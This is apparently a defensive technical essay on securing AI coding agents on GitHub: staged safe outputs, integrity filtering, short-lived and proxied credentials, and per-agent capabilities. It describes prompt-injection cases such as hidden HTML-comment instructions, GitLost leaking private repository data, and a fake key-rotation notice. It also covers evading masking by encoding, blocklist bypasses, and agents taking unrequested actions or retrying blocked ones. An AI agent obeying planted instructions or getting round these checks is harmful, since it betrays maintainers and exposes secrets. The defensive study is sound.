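To comment on an issue or propose a fix, the agent uses one of the tools that GitHub calls "safe outputs". The tool checks the form of the request and adds it to a file, without changing anything on GitHub. After the agent exits, separate jobs download the file and carry out the requests. Each job should have only the permissions for its own kind of write, so the job that posts comments has Issues (write) but cannot change the code.

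The maintainer decides which kinds of write to allow and how many. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* gives a default limit of one per run for actions such as creating or closing an issue. Unless the maintainer chooses otherwise, the software also takes the target from the event that started the run, so an agent triggered by issue 412 can ask to comment on that issue but not on issue 57.

Ordinary code then checks the content. It can remove links to unapproved sites, and it searches the agent's output files for the workflow's secrets and masks them. The search matches only exact values, so an agent that had obtained a key could probably get it through by encoding it first. That is a good reason to keep the key out of the agent's reach.

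GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes a process with more steps for code changes. The software exports the agent's commits as a patch file. A separate job fetches the latest version of the target branch, applies the patch to a new branch and opens a pull request. If somebody has changed the same lines in the meantime, the job applies the patch to the older version that the agent started from and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve. By default, a run can open one pull request, with at most 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes of changes. The pull request is a draft, and the agent cannot change that setting.

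Unless the maintainer has chosen a different policy, the job also refuses patches that change package manifests (the files that list a project's dependencies), agent instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, or anything in a top-level folder whose name starts with a dot. Those folders include `.github`, so the agent cannot add a new CI workflow to its fix, even though the job that opens the pull request has Contents (write) permission.

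Before any write job starts, a second model examines the proposed changes. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, this model receives the original task, the agent's requests and the patch, and checks them for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds any, or if the check crashes, the workflow stops without writing anything. Maintainers can add conventional scanners or turn the check off. Rojas reports that they can also require a human reviewer before any write job runs.

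GitHub logs activity at each boundary. The firewall records network destinations, the model proxy records requests to the model, and the gateway records tool calls. If the agent proposes a strange patch, a maintainer can trace which issue it read and what it then tried to do. The logs help with an investigation but don't prevent the first leak.

### Integrity filtering

Staged writes limit what leaves the agent. GitHub added integrity filtering to limit what reaches it, according to who wrote each item and whether a maintainer has vetted it. The filter sorts content into levels:

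| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch |
| `approved` | Items from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| `unapproved` | Items from other contributors, including first-time contributors |
| `none` | Items from anonymous users and newcomers with no history |
| `blocked` | Items from users whom the maintainers have blocked |

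The workflow's settings specify a minimum level. When the agent requests a list of issues, a GitHub-specific component labels each item in the reply. A second program compares those labels with the minimum and removes any item below it before the model sees it. The decision doesn't depend on an item's wording, so rephrasing doesn't help an attacker.

The method comes from decentralized information flow control, an established approach to computer security. It gives each agent and each piece of data two sets of tags. The secrecy set, *S*, records where information came from, and the integrity set, *I*, records how far to trust it. An agent may read an item only if

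*S*(item) ⊆ *S*(agent) and *I*(item) ⊇ *I*(agent),

and may write to a destination only if

*S*(destination) ⊇ *S*(agent) and *I*(destination) ⊆ *I*(agent).

If an agent has a private repository's tag in its secrecy set, the rule for writing would stop it from commenting on a public issue, which lacks that tag. GitHub Next concedes that the filter doesn't yet enforce this half of the system. The filter tracks the movement of private data but does not block it. Rojas mentions that the general release added "enclaves", which GitHub designed to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories.

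Agents that keep notes between runs need a further safeguard. A run that reads strangers' issues could save a planted instruction, and a later run that otherwise reads only trusted content could pick it up from the notes. GitHub's specification describes a separate branch of the stored memory for each integrity level, and each branch holds only notes written by runs at that level.

The filter is awkward for triage because the default minimum in public repositories, `approved`, hides outsiders' reports, which are often the ones that need triage. GitHub Next suggests `unapproved` for triage agents, but that still excludes newcomers with no history, who may include the person who found the extractor flaw.

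A maintainer can bypass this for an individual item by promoting it to `approved` with a label or emoji reaction specified in the settings. If maintainers disagree, a thumbs-down overrides a thumbs-up. The scheme depends on the security of maintainers' accounts, because the filter also approves anything an attacker posts from a stolen one.

### The archive extractor as an agentic workflow

Suppose the extractor is written in Python and its repository is `example/archive-tools`. The settings for the repair agent might look like this:

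```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [labeled]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
tools:
  github:
    repos: "example/archive-tools"
    min-integrity: approved
    approval-labels: ["triaged"]
network:
  allowed: [defaults, python]
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
  create-pull-request:
```

A newcomer reports the extractor flaw as issue 412. A maintainer reads the issue and adds the `triaged` label, which promotes it to `approved` and starts the workflow. Later comments from strangers stay hidden. GitHub checks that the maintainer is allowed to start the run, then a job copies the repository into place and starts the agent.

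The agent reads the issue through the gateway, builds the hostile zip file and confirms that `outside.txt` is written one folder too high. It fixes the path check, adds a regression test and asks for a pull request and a comment. The second model checks both requests. Other jobs then post the comment on issue 412 and open the draft pull request, with a line that closes the issue when somebody merges the fix.

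In case the agent also finds the unreported flaw in the code for tar files, the maintainer could allow another safe output, which files a code-scanning alert that the public cannot see.

Now suppose that the newcomer hid instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display on the issue's page. The maintainer approves the issue without seeing them, and the agent follows them:

| Planted instruction | Result |
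|---|---|
| Send the project's write token to an outside server | The agent has no write token, and the firewall blocks the server |
| Push to the main branch | The agent's job has no permission to write |
| Add a CI workflow that reveals the release key | The pull request job refuses any patch that touches `.github` |
| Close the other open issues | The settings don't allow the agent to close issues |
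| Comment that the flaw is harmless | The comment appears unless the second model objects |
| Put a weakness in the fix | A draft pull request appears unless the second model objects |

The first four attacks fail because of limits the agent cannot remove by persuasion. The last two use channels the agent needs for its job, so only the second model and the maintainers can stop them.

### Malicious patches

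A staged patch may still be malicious. A hijacked agent could deliberately write the faulty path check that passes the regression test but still lets files into `/srv/app/uploads-old`. GitHub's specification acknowledges the similar risk that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits.

The second model only partly solves this. It should catch crude attacks, such as a patch that sends passwords to a website, but it may miss the faulty path check, which looks like an ordinary mistake. By default it runs on the same AI engine as the agent, so both may overlook the same flaws. It also has to read the agent's output, which a hijacked agent could fill with instructions for it. A conventional scanner can't be manipulated by such instructions, but it recognises only the patterns that somebody wrote into it.

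An agent can propose a bad patch under any design. An agent with a write token can also push to unprotected branches and approve other pull requests. Staging the patch at least gives software and people a chance to inspect it before it reaches the repository.

Pull requests from these workflows do not trigger the project's CI jobs unless the maintainer arranges it, so a test script that the agent has altered won't immediately run with a job's secrets. However, a reviewer may first see the patch without test results.

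### Planted instructions in the bundle

Collecting the context in advance does not make it safe, because it still includes the stranger's issue, and the code can carry instructions too. *GitInject* describes how an outsider can add a configuration file in a pull request, and the agent then loads that file as instructions that take priority over ordinary text.

Cleaning the text helps only a little. Before GitHub passes an issue's text to an agent, it removes control characters, turns HTML tags into plain parentheses and replaces links to untrusted sites. This blocks some tricks, but not a plain-English instruction to call the flaw harmless.

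Many maintainers rely on a warning in the prompt to guard against prompt injection. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of what people write in workflow files, quotes a Microsoft Azure workflow that tells its agent to treat issue and comment text as untrusted. The advice is sound, but an injection succeeds by making the agent ignore it.

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined 881 workflows in which untrusted text could reach an agent and influence what it does. Only 56 (6.4%) had an effective guard of their own, while 335 benefited from a guard in a component they used. The study recommends that public workflows pass the agent only an issue's number and let it fetch the text with a restricted command.

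This advice to have the agent fetch the issue conflicts with the pure form of pre-arranged context, in which trusted software copies the text in. The advice is probably meant to keep a stranger's words from mixing with the maintainer's instructions, but trusted software can also do that by putting the issue in a separate file. In GitHub's system, there is another reason to fetch the issue. The integrity filter acts on requests the agent makes through the gateway, so a maintainer can't count on it to screen an issue pasted into the prompt.

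An agent can still follow instructions from a separate file. The study also recommends restricting outputs to validated values, such as a fixed set of labels, which limits the damage from an injection that the other measures miss. This recommendation supports the pure form's four-answer verdict.

### Leaks without a stolen credential

An attacker may be able to get private data without a token. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes GitLost, an attack that the company Noma Security demonstrated against an agentic workflow that could read the organization's private repositories and post public comments. Hidden instructions in an issue made the agent copy private data into a comment. The staged write worked as intended, because the maintainer had allowed comments.

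Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to excessive permissions and a guardrail that an attacker could get around with the right wording, more than to missing defences. That is fair, since a triage agent for one public project has no need to read private repositories. But the leak also shows that "no credential" is too weak a rule, because the agent in GitLost could use the gateway's access without seeing the gateway's token. In the pure form, the extractor's bundle would contain public code and a public report, so the same attack would expose nothing private.

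GitHub's default protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). A maintainer who adds a custom job to label issues, for example, has to secure it without GitHub's checks.

### Security and utility

GitHub acknowledges that keeping secrets from agents involves "a fundamental trade-off between security and utility". It compromises by exposing the host machine's files to agents because they need compilers, and by letting them read a repository live because its old issues and commits are useful.

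Supporters of the restrictive design can answer that most of the work on the extractor needs neither a token nor a network connection once the code, its libraries and the report are in the sandbox. If something is missing, the agent can report it, and a maintainer can add it and run the agent again. GitHub's system always offers tools for reporting a missing tool or missing data, much like Cloudflare's wishlist.

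That answer is weaker when the missing item is hard to foresee, such as the configuration of a production server, or when each extra run delays an urgent fix. GitHub's specification itself rejects manual approval of every action as a bottleneck. Missing context makes a restricted agent less reliable, but its failures are at least visible, whereas a hijacked agent with a token may do damage before anyone notices.

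## The case for a short-lived or proxied credential

If an agent stops after returning a patch, someone has to collect the test output or review comments and start another run whenever the project's tests fail on the pull request or a reviewer asks for a change. Supporters of short-lived and proxied credentials would rather give the agent live access to the repository so that it can keep working until the fix is ready to merge. They accept that an attacker may hijack the agent, and they limit the damage by restricting what a credential covers, how long it lasts and who holds it.

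### Work that depends on live access

Suppose the extractor project also runs its tests on Windows, where a backslash separates folders too. The agent's fix splits file names only at forward slashes, so an archive entry named `..\outside.txt` gets past it and the Windows job fails. An agent with live access can read the log, correct the path check and push again. Anthropic's Auto-fix feature works this way. GitHub sends Anthropic's agent, Claude, an event when a check fails or a reviewer comments on a pull request, and Claude pushes a correction if it is confident in one.

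Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, argue that coding agents are useful mainly because they can work for long stretches without supervision. They can read compiler errors and try again, look up facts and install missing libraries. Most of this benefit disappears if a developer has to approve each command, and Vyskočil et al. expect that most developers would eventually allow everything. They argue from experience and report no measurements. An agent can compile and test code in a sandbox without a credential, so the case for giving it one depends on the steps that involve GitHub, such as reading a private project's test results or pushing a correction.

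### Issuing a token for one task

In a project that uses a GitHub App, a small trusted service can tie the token to the life of the task:

1. A maintainer labels issue 412, and GitHub notifies the service. The notification includes the ID of the app's installation.
2. The service checks that this person may start an agent, and looks up the repository and permissions that the task needs.
3. The service uses the app's private key to sign a short statement of which app it is. It sends this to GitHub with the list of repositories and permissions.
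4. GitHub returns the token, its expiry time and a record of what it covers. The service passes the token to the agent or to a credential proxy.
5. When the agent exits, the service revokes the token. If the service crashes first, the token still expires an hour after GitHub issued it.

No model helps choose the permissions. If the agent could request its own, an instruction planted in the issue could make it request more.

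A long task should get new tokens from the trusted service, which can first check that the task is still running. GitHub's software library for apps automatically requests a new token when the old one expires, but it needs the app's private key, which should stay out of the sandbox.

The service can also issue different tokens for different parts of a task. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes "lingering authority", in which a permission granted for one subtask remains valid after the subtask ends. PORTICO, one of the surveyed systems, withdraws each permission as soon as its subtask ends. For the extractor, the service could issue a read token for the investigation and a write token only after a test has reproduced the flaw. This helps most if the repair starts in a fresh session, because otherwise the agent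 may still be following an instruction it read during the investigation.

### Repository-hours

A simple way to compare two tokens is to multiply the number of repositories each one covers by the number of hours it works:

| Token | Calculation | Repository-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One repository for one hour | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| 40 repositories for 90 days | 40 × 90 × 24 | 86,400 |

The ratio exaggerates the benefit for an agent that works regularly. A company that scans each of the 40 repositories for an hour every night issues 3,600 one-hour tokens in 90 days, so its total exposure falls by a factor of 24. Because each token covers only one repository, an attacker who hijacks one scan also gets no access to the other 39.

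Repository-hours are a reasonable guide to the danger from a token that leaks and is found later, for example in an old log. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a survey of public GitHub repositories that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid. If they had all been credentials that expired after an hour, almost none would have worked by the time a stranger found them.

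Repository-hours are much less useful for measuring the risk of an attack during the task. A hijacked agent can copy a private repository or push a malicious commit within a minute, so cutting a token's lifetime from an hour to ten minutes would hardly hinder it. The measure also counts read and write access equally, and gives an abandoned demo project the same weight as the code that handles a company's logins.

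### How a credential proxy works

A short-lived token limits what a thief can do with it, while a credential proxy aims to prevent the theft. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), an audit found healthcare agents' credentials scattered across shell start-up files, project settings and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. The remedy was to keep all the credentials in a proxy beside each agent, so that the agent's own container held none.

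Anthropic recommends this pattern in its deployment guidance for Claude Code, its coding agent. The proxy hides the credential, and it can also restrict which addresses the agent contacts and log each request. The company then has only one place to protect.

Docker Sandboxes, which run each agent in a small virtual machine, work this way. Docker's *Architecture* describes the path of a request. Suppose the agent wants to open a pull request for the extractor. Its request contains a placeholder, such as `proxy-managed`, instead of the token. The request goes from the virtual machine to a proxy on the developer's computer, which checks whether the network policy allows a connection to GitHub. If it does, the proxy retrieves the real token and substitutes it for the placeholder. GitHub receives an ordinary authenticated request, and its reply returns through the proxy. A hostile program that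 searches the virtual machine finds only the placeholder.

Encryption complicates this because HTTPS hides the contents of a request from everything between the agent and GitHub, normally including a proxy. Anthropic describes two solutions. In one, the agent calls a custom tool, and a service outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request. In the other, the proxy decrypts the agent's traffic, adds the credential and encrypts it again, which works only if the programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate. The second method lets the agent use ordinary command-line tools, but it takes more work to maintain, and some programs ignore the proxy settings and try to connect directly.

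A service can also reveal a proxied credential to the agent by repeating it in a reply, for example in an error message that quotes the request. Docker searches replies for user-defined secrets and masks any match, but warns that the filter cannot recognise every altered form.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a proxy built by their own employer, Corvic. Code in the sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub, although they could find no token in the sandbox's environment variables or files, or in the request the code had prepared. They then sent requests to three sites that return whatever they receive, and none returned a credential. All 16 checks had the expected result, but the test was small and did not cover redirects, which might carry a credential to another site. A separate connection to an economic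 data service leaked nothing, but it failed because the proxy put the key in a header and the service expected it in the web address, so the agent could not do its work.

A hidden credential can still be long-lived. Docker's *Manage credentials* suggests setting up GitHub access with `gh auth token`, which retrieves the token that the developer's GitHub command-line tool uses. That token may well give access to every repository the developer can access. Docker makes it available to every sandbox unless the developer limits it to one.

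The same feature offers a better option, because Docker accepts any command that prints a secret. A developer could supply a script that requests an installation token for `archive-tools` alone. The token expires after an hour, and by default the proxy keeps a secret for only 55 minutes before running the command again.

### Terok's vault and git gate

Vyskočil and colleagues built Terok, an open-source system, to let agents work unsupervised. Each task runs in its own container, where the agent can run anything. A firewall blocks outside connections that the user has not allowed, and a desktop notification prompts the user to decide on new ones. A vault outside the container holds the key for the language model and the login for the hosting site, and a proxy adds them to the agent's traffic.

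Before the task starts, Terok copies the project to a stand-in repository on the user's computer, which it calls the git gate. The agent pulls from and pushes to this copy as though it were GitHub. The user then decides which commits to pass on to the real repository and when to bring new work from there into the copy.

For the extractor, the agent might push six commits as it tries different path checks. The user can review just the final result and then forward it. If a planted instruction makes the agent overwrite the main branch or delete every other branch, the damage is limited to the copy. The agent also cannot read any branch that the user left out of the copy.

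Docker's clone mode is similar. The agent works on a private clone, and its commits reach the developer's repository only when the developer fetches and merges them. However, Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that the agent can still read the whole original folder, including untracked files such as `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. Terok's gate should avoid this leak, because a git repository contains only what somebody has committed.

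The git gate resembles a staged write, except that the agent can use ordinary git commands and push any number of times. But the user must review what the agent produced, which Vyskočil and colleagues concede is hard if the agent has hidden something. The gate also does not yet carry issues or pull requests, so the agent cannot answer a reviewer or read the failed Windows test unless the user passes the information along. The researchers plan to add both if they can do so safely.

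### Using a token without seeing it

The main weakness of a credential proxy is that an attacker who can't steal the token can still use it through the agent. Suppose the hidden text in issue 412 tells the agent to approve and merge a malicious pull request. The agent sends the request with a placeholder, the proxy substitutes a valid token, and GitHub carries it out.

Security researchers call this a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the agent's version the same way, as a use of the agent's permission that nobody intended.

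Docker keeps the private SSH keys that developers use to log in to GitHub and sign commits on the developer's computer, but any process in the sandbox can use them to authenticate or sign. Docker's standard setups allow this by default when the developer is running an SSH agent, the program that holds the keys. A malicious library installed by the extractor's build could therefore push code under the developer's name, or sign a commit so that it appears genuine, without copying a key.

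Kenney and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own product. They scored eight threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, with a maximum of 25:

| Threat | Without the proxy | With the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| The agent sends a credential to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Planted instructions redirect the agent | 25 | 12 |
| The credential allows too much | 20 | 15 |

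These numbers are the researchers' own judgements, so their exact values mean little. But the pattern is persuasive, because hiding a token that can write to a repository doesn't remove its write access.

Restricting the agent's network access does not solve the problem either, because the agent needs GitHub and an attacker can read what it posts publicly there. With a broad token, a hijacked agent could leak private code in a public comment, as in the GitLost attack. Anthropic warns operators to watch for this whenever an agent has a permissive credential for an allowed site. A token limited to `archive-tools` would prevent that leak, but not a bad merge in `archive-tools`.

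### Checking each request

Supporters reply that trusted software should check each request against permissions stored outside the conversation, where nothing the agent reads can change them. The agent's requests already pass through the proxy, so the proxy can run this check before adding the token.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the company's git proxy for the web version of Claude Code. The sandbox has only a limited credential for this proxy. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the git request, including whether the agent is pushing to the branch set for the task, before it attaches the real GitHub token.

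A proxy allows finer control than GitHub's own permissions. The Contents (write) permission lets an agent both push a branch and merge a pull request, but these actions use different requests, so a proxy can allow the push and refuse the merge. Listing the requests the agent may make is safer than listing those it may not, because GitHub also has a second interface, GraphQL, that accepts every kind of operation at a single address. A proxy that blocked only the usual address for merging would miss a merge sent through GraphQL. Lists of forbidden shell commands often fail for similar reasons. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 such lists from public repositories, in which between 69.0% and 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the method.

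Somebody also has to write the list correctly. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, can allow reads from GitHub's API and refuse writes. In NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, the agent looks up why the proxy refused its push and drafts a new policy that would permit it. The user checks that the draft covers only the intended repository before applying it. This is practical because the agent knows which requests failed. But a hijacked agent could add an extra permission to the draft, and the user would have to notice it.

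Other researchers propose granting agents individual actions instead of general permissions. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) present a local broker that holds the secrets and offers the agent a narrow action instead of a key. They have a prototype and an evaluation plan. *SUDP* (2026) delegates one authorized operation at a time, such as opening one pull request from `agent/fix-extractor` to the main branch. This is close to a staged write, but the agent can see the result and respond to it while it is still working.

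### Separate permissions for each agent

A list of permitted requests still has to include everything the task needs, and an attacker can misuse anything on it. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) address this by dividing a task among several agents with different permissions. Their system, CapScope, controls access to files and commands, but the same method could apply to GitHub credentials.

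Before any agent opens a file, a separate model call receives the user's request and the project's file names, but not the files' contents. It predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks this prediction and sets it as the fixed limit on permissions for the whole task. An orchestrator agent then assigns work to other agents, each of which receives only some of those permissions. The harness stores the permissions outside the models' context and checks them before every tool call.

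A permission, or capability, is a pair (*e*, *φ*). Here *e* is a type of action (read, write or execute) and *φ* is a test of the action's details, such as whether a file lies in a certain folder. If Σ is the set of capabilities an agent holds, the harness allows a call to tool *t* with details *a* only if

there is some (*e*, *φ*) in Σ such that *t* performs an action of type *e* and *φ*(*a*) is true.

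An agent that delegates work cannot widen a permission. The harness grants a capability (*e*, *φ′*) only if the ceiling already has some (*e*, *φ*) that permits everything *φ′* does:

*φ′*(*a*) ⇒ *φ*(*a*) for every *a*.

For example, permission to write anywhere in `src/` can become permission to write to `src/parser.py`, but not the reverse. The code resolves `..` in a path before comparing it, a precaution the archive extractor lacked.

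Bouras and colleagues describe a developer who asks AI agents to repair a login module. One agent runs the tests and another edits the code. A hostile test prints a fake notice that the signing key has changed and must be replaced in `src/auth/keys.py`. A list of forbidden actions would probably not block this edit, because the file is ordinary source code. A single policy for the whole task would allow it, because the repair requires writing to that folder. CapScope blocks it, because the agent that read the notice can run tests but cannot write.

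The experiment compared four ways of controlling the agents on five small Python repairs. The researchers planted instructions in one of five places: the README, the agent instruction file `AGENTS.md`, a skill file (a reusable set of instructions), a source comment or the test output. They ran each combination three times with the model qwen3.5-flash, for 300 runs in total.

| Control | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
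|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for each task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

Under CapScope, the planted instructions still led an agent to attempt the attacker's action in 34 of 75 runs, but the harness usually blocked it. All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`. Bouras and colleagues explain that such attacks can succeed when an agent has a broader permission than it needs, or when planted text leads the orchestrator to grant one.

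CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the uncontrolled agents, too small a difference to show much. Only two of its seven failures happened because the initial prediction left out a necessary permission. The slowdown is clearer, and part of it probably came from agents that kept retrying after a refusal, as they did in 27 of the 34 runs in which they attempted the attack. A user watching them could have stopped them.

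The fall from 33 successful attacks to 3 is large enough to take seriously, even though the experiment used one model and five small projects. But the researchers planted the same text under all four controls, whereas an attacker who knew about CapScope would target the orchestrator or the agent that edits the code, because those have more useful permissions. CapScope also does not control what a permitted command does once it starts. An agent that can run the tests can run any hostile code in them, so it still needs a sandbox.

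For the extractor, this approach would give the triage agent read access to the issue and the repair agent permission to push to one branch. The repair agent should receive a structured description of the flaw instead of the stranger's text, which contains the planted instructions.

Permissions also don't stop an agent from taking allowed actions that nobody requested. Rashidi cites an experiment in which Claude Code did this in none of its runs when the prompt stated what it was authorized to do, but in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. The survey found no study that tested an isolation system and an access-control system on a shared benchmark, so it is unclear how far request checks can replace the stricter practice of giving the agent no credential.

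### Delegation from a person to an agent

GitHub attributes whatever an agent does with a developer's token to the developer, so its records don't show which of them acted or who authorized the work. OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, can record both. Its token exchange method, published in 2020, lets a token identify a subject, on whose behalf an action is taken, and an actor, who takes it. For the extractor, the subject would be the maintainer who labelled the issue, and the actor would be the repair agent.

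A chain of agents makes this harder. *Delegation Without Trust* proposes that every step in the chain carry cryptographic evidence tracing it to a human's permission. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an operator can run hundreds of copies of an agent at once with the same credential, so a valid credential does not show which copy acted. It also does not show that the person wanted the action.

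Ganesan proposes a more complete system, the Agent Authenticator. It adapts passkeys, which replace passwords with a pair of cryptographic keys for each website. The private key stays in the device's secure hardware, and the browser prevents a key made for one site from working on another. An agent cannot use an ordinary passkey unattended because each login requires a person's touch, face or PIN.

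In Ganesan's design, a separate program holds a different key for each service the agent uses. The person uses their passkey to sign a mandate that states which services and actions the agent may use, which actions require fresh approval and when the permission ends. A mandate for the extractor might allow pushes to `agent/fix-extractor` and one pull request until midnight, but require approval to publish a security advisory.

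Before the agent acts, the program checks the mandate and signs a statement of the action. The harness, not the model, supplies the address of the service, so an attacker cannot use a planted instruction to get a signature for their own site. If the action needs approval, the person sees a description of it on their phone, and their approval covers only that action. The service verifies the signatures and issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key, so a thief cannot use the token without that key. The program also keeps a signed log that links each action to the agent and the person's mandate.

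If the agent delegates part of the work, the second agent's mandate can only be narrower than the first's. A person or company can end the arrangement early by revoking the credential.

Ganesan compares the design with five real incidents and expects it would have blocked three and contained the other two. In one, a malicious GitHub issue led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request. The mandate would have limited the agent to named repositories. These are predictions from the design, because Ganesan has not yet built a full version or measured its performance.

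Ganesan's proposal could be weaker in practice. Secure hardware prevents a key from being copied, but most desktop operating systems cannot reliably identify which program requested a signature. People may also approve requests without reading them. Finally, the new signatures work only with services that accept them. For other services, Ganesan's program would obtain an ordinary token and keep it from the model, much as existing credential proxies do.

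Standards bodies are working on parts of this problem. Ganesan reports that a centre at the US standards agency NIST has begun a project on identity and authorization for software and AI agents, and has published a concept paper and a summary of comments. One draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) combines OAuth with existing ways of identifying running programs. It treats an agent as another running program and does not tie the agent's keys to a device or to a person's passkey.

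Another IETF draft, ID-JAG, lets a company's login system decide which applications an agent may reach on an employee's behalf. Some login providers have adopted it for agents, and MCP uses it too. It would let a company manage access centrally, but it starts from the employee's login and provides no evidence about the agent's key or the machine it runs on. A third proposal, AAuth, gives every agent its own key and has it sign each request. All three drafts are still unfinished, so a project that sets up a repair agent today has to rely mainly on GitHub's existing tokens and its own checks.

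## The case for persistent credentials

A maintainer who wants an agent to repair an archive extractor probably already has everything it needs on their laptop: the code, the build tools and a GitHub login. The agent can read the issue, look up failed tests, push a branch and open a pull request with `gh`, the command-line tool the maintainer already uses. Nobody has to register an app, write a service that issues tokens or work out a list of permissions first.

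### Tasks that grow

The convenience matters most when a task turns out to be larger than it looked. Suppose the agent traces the faulty path check to a helper function that other teams copied into three more repositories. An agent with the maintainer's login can find the copies, check which ones unpack strangers' archives and prepare a fix for each. An agent whose token covers only `archive-tools` has to stop and ask for another. Issuing a token for a single task requires a list of the repositories involved, and here nobody has that list until the agent has investigated. The service that issues tokens could cover all of the organization's repositories, but that gives up much of the benefit of limiting a token to one task.

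The work may also involve a private package registry, a ticket tracker or a test database, each with its own kind of login. A developer who has already set up these logins can let the agent use them immediately.

Switching to short-lived tokens doesn't eliminate persistent credentials. The service that issues one-hour GitHub tokens keeps an app's private key, and a credential proxy on a laptop may hold the developer's ordinary login. A small project may reasonably doubt that it can secure such a service better than its maintainers secure their own laptops.

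Another argument for persistent credentials is that continuous scanning requires access that outlasts any single task. Suppose researchers announce a flaw in a popular zip library on a Saturday. A company would like to know by Sunday which of its repositories use the library, but an agent that needs a person to authorize each run would have to wait for approval on Monday. This doesn't mean that the secret the agent uses to authenticate must also outlast the task.

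### Three forms of persistent access

People use "persistent credentials" for three arrangements that carry quite different risks:

| Arrangement | Identity on GitHub | How long a stolen token works | How the access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local agent inherits a developer's token | The developer | Until it expires or the developer revokes it | The developer revokes the token, which also logs out any other tool that uses it |
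| A dedicated bot account has a standing token | The bot | Until it expires or somebody revokes it | Somebody revokes the token or removes the bot's access |
| A standing app installation issues short-lived tokens | The app | One hour at most | An administrator removes the app |

A bot account is safer than a developer's login in one respect, because an administrator can give it a limited role and access to only a few repositories. Someone still has to store its token, though, and an employee who leaves may be the only person who knows where it is.

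An app installation provides lasting access through temporary tokens. When an administrator installs an app on 40 repositories, GitHub records that the app may act on them. That record remains until somebody removes the app, and it isn't a secret that anyone could steal. For each scan, the app's service uses its private key to request a new token, which expires after an hour. If GitHub issues a token at 2:00 for the nightly scan of `archive-tools` and a hostile build script sends it to an attacker at 2:10, the attacker can use it for 50 minutes. The next night's scan gets a different token without anyone having to approve it or change any settings.

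The private key still needs protection, and an attacker who can only plant text in issues gets a new chance each time the agent runs.

Continuous scanning is therefore a good reason to install an app, but a poor one to leave a token that never expires on the scanning machine. A bot's standing token is easier to justify where its operator can't install an app, such as in other people's projects. Letting an agent use the developer's own login is easiest to justify in a local session where the developer can see what the agent does.

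That session is still risky. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns about agents that have a developer's full permissions and take every action without asking for approval. An attacker who hijacks one could do as much damage as by compromising a developer's workstation. Supporters of inherited logins need to show that a sandbox and approval prompts can reduce that damage.

### The Apache Magpie setup

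Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes one careful attempt. Magpie is a framework for agents that handle a project's security reports, including ones that the project hasn't yet made public. A maintainer runs Claude Code behind four layers of protection:

| Layer | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clean environment | Starts the agent without the keys and tokens in the user's shell variables | Secrets stored in files |
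| File sandbox | Hides files outside the project from the shell commands that the agent runs | The agent's own file tools, and commands exempt from the sandbox |
| Tool denials | Stop the agent's file tools from opening password files, and block commands such as `curl` | Blocked commands in a disguised form |
| Forced confirmation | Asks the user before a push, a pull request or another write that other people can see | The same commands in a disguised form |

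The clean environment guards against leaks that can happen without a bad decision by the agent. Many developers keep keys in their shell's start-up file, and every program started from that shell inherits them as environment variables. Even if the agent never looks at these variables, a test script it runs could.

The next two layers, the sandbox and the denial rules, have to work together. Suppose the report about the extractor contains a request for the agent to include the contents of `~/.aws/credentials`, a file of cloud keys, "for context". A shell command to print the file would fail. On Linux, the file doesn't exist inside the sandbox, and on a Mac, the operating system blocks access to it. But the agent also has a built-in tool for reading files, which runs outside the sandbox with the user's own access, so only a denial rule stops it from opening the file.

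`gh` needs the maintainer's GitHub token, so Magpie runs it outside the sandbox. The agent can use `gh` to open a pull request, but neither the agent nor any sandboxed command can read the file that holds the token. This gives a persistent login the main advantage of a credential proxy, but also its main weakness, since a hijacked agent can use the login without seeing it.

Magpie's documentation acknowledges that its rules on commands offer little protection. A rule against `curl` doesn't stop a Python script from making the same request, and a blocked command can still run if it comes second in a chain. These rules are meant to catch careless attempts. Magpie relies mainly on a list of websites that sandboxed commands may contact, because the list applies however the agent writes the command.

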